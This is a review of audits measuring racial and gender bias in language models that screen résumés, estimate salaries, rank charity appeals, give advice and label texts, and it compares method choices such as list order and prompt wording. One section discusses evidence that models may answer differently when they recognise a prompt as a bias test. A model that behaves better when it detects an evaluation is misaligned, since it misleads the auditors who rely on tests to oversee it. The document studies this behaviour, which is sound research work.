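OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times without changing its name, so the four audits may not have tested the same version. Even so, one GPT-3.5 result is a poor guide to how models of its generation generally treated applicants.

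Other models from 2023 make the start of the trend look even less certain. An and colleagues report acceptance rates separately for men and women. When the two rates are averaged for each race, Black names lead by 0.8 to 1.0 points in Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, while White names lead by 1.6 points in the third size of Llama 2. Gaebler and colleagues found that the models they tested generally rated minority candidates higher, and those models included two from 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant and Claude 2. So some models probably leaned toward Black names before 2024, at least on some tasks. The later end of the trend has much better support, because none of the thirteen models tested, from eight developers, clearly leaned toward White names.

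That support covers only one way of asking about one pair of groups. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with two versions of each job ad. One used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", and the other openly welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. Non-White candidates received much lower recommendation scores with the "cultural fit" wording. The researchers stated each candidate's race outright, which is a far stronger cue than a name. They also didn't test a neutral ad, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the welcoming version raising scores. Still, the wording of an ad clearly can change how these models treat non-White candidates. By contrast, a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, which Young and Matthews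 summarize, found no significant effect in any of 36 planned comparisons.

The audits also leave out the newest models, those released in the autumn of 2026. The newest in Gao and colleagues' panel dates from April 2026. Keita and colleagues published their audit in November 2026, but their five models include GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024.

### Salaries, job lists and written rationales

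Keita and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral for an estimated salary, a ranked list of ten suitable jobs and a short recommendation for each applicant. They used 2,484 anonymized résumés from a public dataset, which they treat as realistic stand-ins for applications. Each résumé had twelve versions, a male and a female one for each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. They gave each model every version twice, instructing it to act once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert trained in fairness.

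When told to consider the whole profile, all five models in both roles gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average than the female versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. This held within every racial group. The fairness training in the senior expert's description didn't reliably narrow the gap.

Race differences varied much more. Six groups make 15 pairs, and each pair was compared among men and among women, for a total of 30 comparisons per model. In the recruiter role, GPT-3.5 showed 19 significant differences, GPT-4o-mini 17, DeepSeek 16, Mistral 5 and Llama none. Across models, the Asian versions tended to receive the highest estimates and the White and Native American versions the lowest.

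Each version also had a line about the candidate's affiliations and, for some groups, a language, so that order isn't a ranking of names alone. In the White versions, the line mentioned a university alumni network and volunteer mentoring. When the researchers asked four models to identify each candidate's group, the models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8% of the time. The low estimates for White candidates may be a response to profiles with no obvious group. An extra language could also be a real qualification. The design can't separate these possibilities from an effect of race.

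The researchers could do better for gender. The male and female versions differed in gender-coded wording ("decisive" for a man, "empathetic" for a woman) as well as in their names. To separate the two, they took 300 résumés and also created the missing combinations, with a man's name on the female-coded wording and a woman's name on the male-coded wording. The "name" here includes the title and pronouns. Let $S_{MF}$ be the salary for a male name with female-coded wording, and so on for the other three combinations. The effect of the name is the average difference it makes under the two kinds of wording, and the effect of the wording is the average difference it makes under the two kinds of name:

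$$N = \frac{(S_{MM} - S_{FM}) + (S_{MF} - S_{FF})}{2}, \qquad W = \frac{(S_{MM} - S_{MF}) + (S_{FM} - S_{FF})}{2}$$

The mixed terms cancel when the two are added, so $N + W = S_{MM} - S_{FF}$, which is exactly the original gap between the male and female versions. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter:

| Model | From the name | From the wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |
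| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The wording raised men's pay estimates in all four models, and the name raised them in three. GPT-4o-mini's name effect of −0.41% is indistinguishable from zero, so this experiment gives no good evidence that it estimates higher pay for men because of their names. In the senior role, only Llama showed a clear effect of the name. With 300 résumés, the exact split between name and wording is uncertain, but the experiment rules out wording as the cause of the whole gap.

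In the other two outputs, noise or copying can easily be mistaken for bias. The lists of jobs for men and women had little overlap, but in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two lists for the identical prompt overlapped no more than lists for a man and a woman did. The male versions got a managerial job as the first suggestion slightly more often, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, but their profiles also contained phrases such as "senior manager", which the model may have copied. In the written recommendations, changing the name alone had almost no detectable effect on how warm or assertive the language was. Racial differences in the recommendations had no clear direction. For the senior expert, 48 of 130 comparisons were significant, 27 in line with a stereotype and 21 against it.

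This appears to conflict with the fourteen-model audit, where GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced women more often than men. One possible explanation is that a model can advance more women while estimating lower salaries for them. The two audits also used different prompts and possibly different versions of DeepSeek, which could account for the difference.

### Did developers overcorrect?

Overcorrection in post-training is the leading explanation for why a model trained on text full of anti-Black associations would favor Black applicants. Discrimination against Black Americans is among the best-known biases in language models, and developers have strong reasons to remove it. If they reward answers that avoid disadvantaging Black people but don't equally penalize answers that disadvantage White people, training could push the model past equal treatment. Developers who test only for bias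 against Black people would miss this.

In the 2025 version of their study, Gaebler and colleagues say the cause is unclear but is likely post-training. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, written by researchers who found a particular disadvantage for Black men, suggests that debiasing procedures "may have overcompensated for certain biases while introducing others". Gao and colleagues consider their results consistent with the same idea.

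The direction of the gaps is the best evidence about their cause. Employers favor White names in field experiments, and a model that simply imitated employers would do the same, yet models from many developers tend to show the opposite preference. Those developers train on similar text and face similar public pressure, so a shared post-training practice is a plausible cause.

Gao and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence, but it depends on one model. They report that models that favor Black names also tend to favor women, as one would expect if a single kind of training produced both leans. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the race gap and the gender gap is about 0.31. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is about −0.07, so the later models show no sign that the two leans go together. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest lean toward women, at 5.80 points, but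 no clear racial lean, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest lean toward Black names and only a modest one toward women.

Overcorrection doesn't easily explain two other findings. GPT-3.5 had also been through post-training, but it favored White names on some tasks and minority names on another. If overcorrection is the explanation, it must therefore come from a particular kind of post-training whose effect depends on the task. The embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested also favored Black names in most tests once the names were equally common. Developers had adapted these models mainly for searching documents, so an attempt to make a chatbot fair is an unlikely cause.

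Explanations other than overcorrection by developers are also possible. Newer models learned from newer text, which may contain more corporate statements about diversity, and telling a model to act as a hiring manager may make those statements influence its answers more. A model might also treat the same credentials as more impressive if it infers that the applicant has faced more obstacles.

The most direct test would compare a model before and after post-training. Some developers release both versions, so a researcher could give each the same pairs of résumés. Because the earlier version may not follow instructions, the researcher would compare the probabilities that each version assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If overcorrection is the cause, the model should lean toward White names before post-training and toward Black names after it. If the earlier version already leans toward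 Black names, the cause lies in the original training text or the prompt. A developer could run an even better test by training two copies that differ only in whether the post-training data include examples about fairness. Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations, and overcorrection remains plausible but far from established.

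### Is a lean toward Black applicants also unfair?

Gao and colleagues think a screener that systematically favors either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment regardless of race. If two candidates have the same education and work history and one loses the interview because of a name, it is no consolation to that person that discrimination usually harms another group. Hiring decisions based on race are also illegal in the United States.

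Wilson and Caliskan object that common methods of removing bias assume that groups should be treated as the same. Drawing on work by Drage and Mackereth, they argue that a remedy must account for the imbalances of power around hiring. A screener that treats groups equally may still pass on inequality from elsewhere.

A rough calculation gives this reply some support. Llama-3.1-8B advanced about 43.5% of Black-named candidates and 40.5% of White-named ones. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, large firms contacted 23.0% of Black-named applicants and 25.1% of White-named ones. If the model screened applications for employers who then responded at those rates, about 10.0% of Black-named and 10.2% of White-named candidates would pass both steps, so the difference in the model's rates would almost exactly cancel the employers' discrimination.

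But it would do so by accident. With Llama-3.3-70B as the screener, the figures would be about 12.0% and 13.0%, and most of the employers' gap would remain. Few employers would know which of these effects their screener had. Someone who believes that hiring should compensate for discrimination still has reason to want the size of the adjustment to be chosen deliberately and open to challenge, and the adjustment to reach the people who need it. A general lean toward Black names may not reach them. Keita and colleagues describe another large audit in which a GPT model gave Black men lower scores.

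## Why do audits of similar models reach opposite verdicts?

Two audits of the same model can disagree because they ask for different kinds of judgement, list the candidates in different orders, or differ in how much they leave the model to decide. These choices can create a racial gap, hide one, or occasionally reverse it. There is strong evidence that order matters, but much weaker evidence that models favor minorities when they rate people one at a time and penalize them when they rank people side by side.

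### Rating people and ranking them

That explanation comes from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the texts by hand, using about 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide, and added names that suggested White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. The models rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5. They also ranked groups of two to five appeals and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

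The table compares each group with White claimants. A minus sign means lower priority, and the brackets hold 95% intervals.

| Claimants | Rating alone (points) | Ranking side by side (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (+0.05 to +0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (+0.02 to +0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (+0.005 to +0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

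Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a penalty. Black claimants lost their advantage in the rankings without falling behind, and the ranking result for Hispanic claimants could be due to chance. The effects are also tiny. A penalty of 0.067 positions is equivalent to dropping one place in about one of every fifteen rankings.

Lukk argues that differences in format can explain why earlier audits conflict. But of the eight earlier audits the paper lists, six showed the model one person at a time. Two of those six found that models favored women and minorities, and four found the opposite, so something other than the choice between rating and ranking must explain that split.

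In some tests the format makes little difference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested how models judge anonymized résumés with subtle signs of ethnicity. Résumés with Indian or Malay associations tended to rank lowest, whether the models compared two résumés directly or scored résumés and drew up a shortlist.

### Does the reversal happen outside charity?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each field, they tested 12 invented profiles, each under the same 40 names. Five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) answered 40,726 requests in total. For each request, a model rated one profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, or ranked four profiles, with ties allowed.

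In the transparent rankings, the four profiles were identical except for the names, which suggested different races. In the disguised rankings, the profiles also differed in quality. The researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every place on the list. This let them estimate the effect of race across all the prompts, even though no single prompt looked like a test of race.

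The 36 planned comparisons set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's, in three fields and three formats. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The main test, chosen before data collection, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. That interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one in the charity test, so this result can't settle the matter alone.

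The equivalence tests are more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the largest effects from the charity test, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. The table shows their results for Black names compared with White names.

| Format and field | Result | Excludes an effect as large as the charity test's? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | +0.047 points (+0.002 to +0.092) | Yes, narrowly: any gap is below 0.084 |
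| Rating, lending | +0.045 points (+0.016 to +0.074) | Yes |
| Rating, triage | +0.003 points (−0.015 to +0.021) | Yes |
| Ranking, hiring | +0.008 positions (−0.044 to +0.060) | Yes: any gap is below 0.052 |
| Ranking, lending | Smallest detectable gap 0.132 positions | No |
| Ranking, triage | Smallest detectable gap 0.232 positions | No |

(The bounds of 0.084 and 0.052 come from 90% intervals, which is why the first is slightly below the top of the 95% interval beside it.)

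So the ratings are consistent with a small advantage for Black applicants, perhaps half the size of the one in the charity test. In hiring and lending, that advantage would have counted as significant without the correction.

The result for hiring rankings has two weaknesses. First, the original 150 disguised rankings were too few, and the researchers added 600 more after seeing the first estimate. They disclose this, but a sample size fixed in advance would have been more convincing. Second, the bound compares Black with White applicants, so it doesn't rule out a hiring penalty for Asian applicants. In the charity test, the ranking penalty of 0.067 fell on Asian claimants.

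To check that their method could find bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. But it couldn't distinguish planted disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero, and the largest demographic effect they found in the rankings was 0.049. The method would therefore catch a large bias, but it may miss the small ones that the audits disagree about.

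They also ran the original charity appeals on their five models. Asian claimants again did slightly worse in rankings and Black claimants slightly better in ratings, but both differences could be due to chance. The reversal may depend on something in those appeals, or on forcing a model to rank people in strict order, which the new study never did. It has been found with only one set of charity appeals, so it can't yet explain in general why audits disagree.

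### Where a candidate appears in the list

In the same disguised rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), about twice the largest demographic effect. However, the estimates are too imprecise to conclude with confidence that the effect of list position is larger.

Smaller models can have a far stronger preference for the name listed first. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five small models sentences such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025" and asked which of two names fitted best. With two equally suitable names, the models would pick the first between 71% and 96% of the time (odds of 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1). Gender, age and popularity all had smaller effects than order, and race had the smallest.

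In an audit that always listed the White name first, a model's preference for the first-listed name would look like racial bias. Bhetwal and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing the order, but a strong order preference can still make a real racial preference look trivial. Suppose a model's preference for White names changes the odds by a factor of 1.47, the largest race effect in the study. If the model has no order preference, that moves a 50% choice by nearly ten percentage points. If it already picks the first-listed name 96% of the time, the same effect moves the choice by only about two points.

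Models sometimes favor the candidate shown second. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models on pairs of résumés in which one was clearly stronger. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked a weaker résumé in second place more often than a stronger one in first place. Because the favored position varies between models and tasks, auditors can't correct for it with a standard adjustment and have to show the candidates in different orders.

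Averaging over both orders can still hide how strongly a model responds to position. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested twelve models, including several built for automated decisions that return a choice with a probability instead of text. Swapping two of the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of answers, depending on the model. In one task, the models read two sentences and judged whether the first was more stereotypical. In the most extreme case, the probability of identifying the stereotypical sentence was 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other. The average of about 0.5 looks like indecision, but the model was almost certain both times and was responding only to position.

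### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

When the models Lukk tested divided money between identical appeals under names of different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the groups were disguised and the appeals also told different stories, the typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. One interpretation is that models behave well when they detect an audit, so transparent tests miss bias.

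Equal treatment is also the correct response to identical appeals. Lukk acknowledges this, but thinks the equal splits are specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the hardship. That comparison isn't quite fair, since many people would see a layoff and a drinking problem as reasons to give different amounts.

Vohra and Ravikiran had a better comparison, because some of their rankings used profiles that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The models tied all of these, just as they tied every transparent test of race. A tie between otherwise identical profiles is therefore not evidence that a model is concealing a racial preference.

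The $121 is also hard to interpret because it averages the size of each model's gap and ignores the direction, so chance differences can't cancel out. Even unbiased models would show some gap on this measure, and chance is more likely to produce one when the appeals tell different stories. The gap is also small compared with the effect of those stories. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose hardship resulted from their own choice.

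Whether models recognize an audit depends heavily on how they are asked. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. The table shows how often the models called it a test of fairness or bias, first when they chose from five listed purposes and then when they answered in their own words. In the placebo rankings, different profiles appeared under names of the same race and gender, so there was no demographic comparison to detect.

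| Ranking | Chose from a list | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, different hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised test of race | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

The list seems to have suggested the answer, since models chose "fairness test" for most placebo rankings. The answers they gave in their own words are probably a better guide, although these were scored with a simple keyword rule that nobody checked against human judgement. By that measure, models described a comparison of identical profiles as a test, whether or not it involved race, but rarely described a disguised one that way. They never described a request to judge a single profile as a fairness test, which is reassuring for audits that present one profile at a time, such as the fourteen-model hiring comparison.

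Recognizing a test afterwards doesn't prove that recognition changed the answer, but two studies of other biases suggest that it could. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and the measured bias fell sharply in almost all the models. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) made prompts look more like standard gender-bias tests, and six models used "they" more and "he" less. A similar change to two published benchmarks shifted the bias scores and sometimes reversed them.

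Gao and Kreiss see no need to assume that the models detected they were being tested. Training text contains many published bias tests, so a model may have learned that neutral answers usually follow such wording. Either way, the model may behave differently in an ordinary workplace than in a test. Neither study tested race, so this weakness is plausible but undemonstrated for transparent name audits.

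### The job ad, the pass mark and the "don't know" option

The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the name. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's test of job ads, Black candidates averaged 8.45 out of 10 and White candidates 7.16 when the ad welcomed underrepresented groups. When the ad stressed "cultural fit", the lead for Black candidates almost disappeared, with averages of 6.25 for Black candidates and 6.16 for White candidates.

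The racial gap did reverse in one of the six models, Mistral, which scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones when the ad stressed cultural fit. It also reversed when the models played the job seeker and rated their own interest, which fell from 8.48 to 6.88 for Black personas and from 8.11 to 7.42 for White personas. Two auditors who each used a different kind of ad would have reached different conclusions.

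These scores measure how well a job suits a person, so a low score may mean the model predicts that the candidate would dislike the employer. An employer choosing between applicants asks for a different judgement, which the ad could affect differently.

A score can show differences that a yes-or-no question misses. Roy and colleagues wrote résumés for 14 jobs, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones. When a software engineer's résumé lost three required qualifications, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When it gained three preferred ones instead, the score rose to 81.2, but the model shortlisted every version every time.

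The pattern also held across 56 combinations of job and model, in which Roy and colleagues checked whether some qualifications counted for more than others. For required qualifications, the scores showed a clear difference in 39 combinations, and the yes-or-no decisions did in only 15. For preferred qualifications, the numbers were 27 and 1. Yes-or-no decisions can easily fail to show the effect of a name, since they can fail to show even the loss of three required qualifications.

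Nemotron-3-Ultra is a likely example. For one orthopedic surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Its yes-or-no decisions roughly matched a pass mark of 56 on its own scale, so both groups would probably have made the shortlist. An audit of scores would report a gap here, and an audit of decisions probably wouldn't. (The other three models showed no significant differences between groups of names.)

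How much a gap in scores affects pass rates depends on how many candidates are close to the pass mark. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and one group's average is 0.05 standard deviations higher than another's. If about half of all candidates pass, the higher-scoring group's pass rate is about two percentage points higher. If about 98% pass, it is about a quarter of a point higher.

The same reasoning weakens one result from Vohra and Ravikiran. The models they tested shortlisted Black and White names at rates only 0.2 percentage points apart, with a very narrow margin of error. With just 12 résumés, a margin that narrow suggests that the models gave almost every name the same answer on each résumé. Few of the résumés can have been borderline, and a name is most likely to change the decision on a borderline résumé.

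Letting a model decline to answer can also hide its leaning toward stereotypes. Mozo Quesada and colleagues used a standard set of questions that ask, for example, which of two people did something when the text doesn't say. The commercial model Jev chose "unknown" for 99.5% of these, but the probabilities it gave the other answers still leaned toward the stereotype. They describe two earlier audits that fit this result. In one, auditors found no demographic effect in Jev and attributed that partly to the "don't know" option. In the other, auditors removed the option and got confident stereotyped answers.

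### What to check before believing one verdict

An audit's verdict can depend on how many different prompts it used. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) gave eight models 200 stereotyped statements in 401 different prompts, then simulated smaller audits of 200 answers each. Audits that used a single prompt missed the overall bias score by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for audits that spread the same number of answers across many prompts. Single-prompt audits also put a pair of models in the wrong order 20.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for many-prompt audits. A verdict from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the overall score, which is itself an average over prompts that the researchers chose.

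Changing the type of task affects audit results more than rewording a prompt within the same task. Gan and colleagues found that rewording changed 10.5% of answers, while repeating the identical prompt changed 6.3%, so much of the apparent sensitivity to wording was ordinary noise. Across four types of task, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped rank at least once, so a claim that one model is less biased than another needs evidence from more than one type.

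A reader should also check that every group received the same cases. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false bias because their schedule had accidentally assigned more of the Black names to weaker applications. With one rewording of their instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap shrank to 0.01 points. Sending more requests does not fix this kind of error, because every repetition contains it.

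An audit should use the model the way an employer will, with the same settings. Many models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and Vohra and Ravikiran switched this reasoning off where they could. When they switched it on for two models, the advantage for Black applicants in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This check was small and exploratory, but it shows that one setting can shift the result by about as much as the bias being measured.

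Finally, a finding is more credible if it holds under reasonable changes to the analysis. Keita and colleagues recalculated the gap between their salary estimates for men and women in 48 ways, and the men's estimates stayed higher.

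## Does a name change advice, medical judgement or the description of a person?

A name can change a model's advice, its medical judgement and its description of a person, but in recent models the changes are mostly small. The largest gaps outside hiring come from an early audit of GPT-4 in which some prompts contained little besides a name. In a recent medical audit, where the models read full cases, the patient's race and sex made almost no difference to pain scores.

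### Advice about someone else

In *What's in a Name?* (2025), first released in 2024, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko ran the audit that produced the $150 and $75 bicycle offers. They asked GPT-4 for a number in 14 situations, such as what to offer for a house or how likely a candidate was to win an election. Each situation had three prompts: one with few details, one with a description, and one with the description plus a relevant number, such as the bicycle's guide price. They ran each of the 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names, which gave 168,000 answers.

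These are some of GPT-4's average answers, with White names first and Black names second:

| Question | Few details | With a description | With a number too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle | $154 / $74 | $342 / $338 | $394 / $394 |
| Offer for a car | $18,718 / $16,410 | $8,199 / $8,175 | $12,461 / $12,315 |
| Offer for a house | $348,488 / $351,640 | $302,528 / $275,710 | $449,675 / $449,412 |
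| Chance of winning at chess | 50% / 50% | 81% / 83% | 76% / 76% |
| Chance of winning a city council seat | 43% / 43% | 43% / 43% | 52% / 45% |
| Rank of a new basketball player | 48th / 46th | 22nd / 16th | 45th / 45th |

The bicycle gap fell from $80 to $4 when the prompt gave the make, model and year. Most buyers would mention these details, and a chatbot could normally ask for them, but the prompts told GPT-4 to reply with only a number.

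Adding detail to the prompt didn't always reduce bias. When the prompt described the house, offers to White sellers were about 10% higher than offers to Black sellers, a gap that was absent when the prompt gave no details. Some of GPT-4's answers included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood.

Salinas and colleagues found that adding a number to the prompt removed the gap in most situations. This seems to work when the number nearly determines the answer. The basketball prompt included the fact that similar players had ranked between 40th and 50th, and the average answer was 45th for every group. The name had nothing left to influence, as was the case when the medical pilot included a patient's own pain rating. The city council prompt gave how much money the candidate had raised, which doesn't translate directly into a chance of winning, and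 the racial gap appeared only after the researchers added that number.

Black women's names did worst in every situation except sports. The bicycle offers had a different pattern, with White men's names far ahead at $226, compared with $86 for Black men's, $81 for White women's and $61 for Black women's. Every Black name had the surname Washington and every White name had the surname Becker, so the design can't rule out a reaction to those surnames, even with 20 first names for each race.

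The 2025 version reports similar purchase results for other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Later audits with more detailed cases, such as Lukk's charity appeals and Vohra and Ravikiran's loan applications, found much less bias. Newer models may be less biased, or the added detail may reduce the name's influence. Running the original bare prompts on current models would help separate these explanations.

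### The user's own name

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested whether a chatbot's answers change with the user's own name. The researchers work at OpenAI. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. They took the first messages of about 1.1 million real English-language conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name.

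To limit how many private chats people read, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers. They gave it two answers to the same message, without saying which name had produced which, and asked whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. If so, GPT-4o also had to identify which answer the stereotype would assign to the woman.

Chance alone can produce such pairs. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" project ideas, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man. Another quarter will do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

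$$\text{net rate} = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

In this example the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0, as it should be.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in a random sample of chats. It was highest for open-ended requests. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the five later models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender. The researchers found no significant difference by race or gender in answer quality, such as accuracy or clarity. They also searched for consistent differences in style or content across 100,000 prompts and found none between Black and White names.

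The race results are less certain than the gender results because GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings less closely for race. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison, twice GPT-4o's figure, so GPT-4o may have missed some stereotypes about Hispanic users, although the researchers conclude that models from other developers were not substantially better raters.

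The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. For example, when the user typed "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o-mini brought up infants if the user was Melissa and chromosomes if the user was Anthony. The final version responded to both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The same kind of comparison could test the overcorrection hypothesis in hiring, though this one covered only gender.

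These rates cover only the effect of the name on the first answer. How people write and what they ask about may also vary between groups, and a test that changes only the name can't detect how a chatbot responds to those differences.

### Judging a person from a short introduction

Researchers and companies also use language models to label large numbers of texts, for example as toxic or professional. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports two experiments testing whether signs of race affect the labels given by 19 models from nine developers.

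The first experiment used 211 short introductions. In one, a person gives a name and says they enjoy quiet moments at home and that routine suits them. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about these people, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. With 200 names from five groups, this produced about 4 million answers. The table shows some of the larger or more consistent gaps. Each number is the share of yes answers for the group's names minus the share for White names of the same gender, in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models.

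| Names | More often yes | Less often yes |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Hireable +3.1, gossipy +1.9, aggressive +1.2 | Self-disciplined −6.0, warm −2.3, educated speaker −2.0 |
| Arab | Hireable +7.6, intelligent +3.8, ambitious +2.4 | Compliant −3.0, self-disciplined −2.6, good communicator −2.4 |
| Asian | Intelligent +4.3, hireable +3.0, creative +2.6 | Sociable −4.0, confident −3.6, leader −3.2 |
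| Hispanic | Intelligent +3.6, analytical +3.5, poor +2.2 | Good communicator −2.8, self-disciplined −2.8, science or technology background −2.7 |

Most of these gaps are between 1 and 6 points. Some match familiar stereotypes, such as the clever Asian employee who isn't seen as a leader, but others don't. For example, the models rated people with Arab names as less angry than people with White names, and people with Asian names as less self-disciplined.

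Only 116 of the 2,964 tests on individual models (19 models × 39 questions × 4 comparisons with White names), or about 4%, were statistically significant after controlling the false discovery rate. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, but none of those gaps was individually significant. Hispanic names had no such advantage, with an average gap of −0.1 points.

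Törnberg therefore relies heavily on how often the models agree about the direction. If the models were independent and had no leaning, all 19 would agree by chance only about once in 260,000 tries. But they all judged the same texts and names, so an oddity in the names could push every model the same way. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older person, and the Arab men's names include Rajesh, which is Indian. The agreement is good evidence that the models react to these names, but weaker evidence that they react to race.

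The second experiment used dialect instead of names. Many, but not all, Black Americans speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which has its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions and sometimes leaving out "is" or "are". Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in standard American English, then applied AAVE features to each without changing its content. The models gave about 144,000 answers to 16 questions.

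The two experiments compare as follows on four of the questions. Gaps are in percentage points, and the number in brackets is how many of the 19 models had a significant gap.

| Question | Black name instead of White name | AAVE instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable? | +3.1 (0) | −30.5 (14) |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 (7) | −14.8 (9) |
| Educated speaker? | −2.0 (1) | −68.8 (19) |
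| Professional tone? | −0.9 (1) | −77.4 (19) |

For hireability, the dialect effect is about ten times as large as the name effect and goes in the opposite direction. The models were also more likely to label AAVE messages as angry (by 15.3 points) and toxic (by 9.1 points). Llama 4 Maverick answered yes to the question about prison for 22% of the AAVE introductions and none of the standard ones.

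The gap in professional tone is the hardest to interpret, because that question is about style and the style did change. The hireability gap is more troubling, because both versions describe the same person. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained away the name bias that auditors can easily spot and left dialect bias largely untouched. However, the experiment included no other informal variety of English, so it can't show how much of the penalty is specific to AAVE.

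### Large changes behind a near-zero average

As with GPT-oss-120b's hiring decisions, an average gap can be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Those changes can be large even if they affect only a few people. Suppose that replacing a White name with a Black one raises the scores of 30 résumés in 1,000, lowers the scores of another 30, each by three points, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is zero, but 60 people get a different score.

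In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem and colleagues looked for such changes in résumé summaries. They had four models write summaries with three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth on how well the candidate suited the job. The factual sentences stayed largely the same whatever the name. The average tone changed by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The final sentence varied more. One measure was agency, or how far the wording presents the candidate as someone who takes charge, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1. For one chief executive job, Llama wrote that a candidate with an Asian woman's name had the ability to direct staff and collaborate with the board, a sentence that scored 0.08. When the same résumé had a Black man's name, Llama listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", which scored 0.90. A human reader might see less difference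 between the two sentences than the gap in scores implies.

To allow for noise, the researchers also ran every prompt twice with the same name. They counted a change as large if it was bigger than 95% of the changes between these same-name runs. In the three open-weight models, changing the name produced large changes more often than rerunning the prompt with the same name. In GPT-4o-mini, the two rates were about the same.

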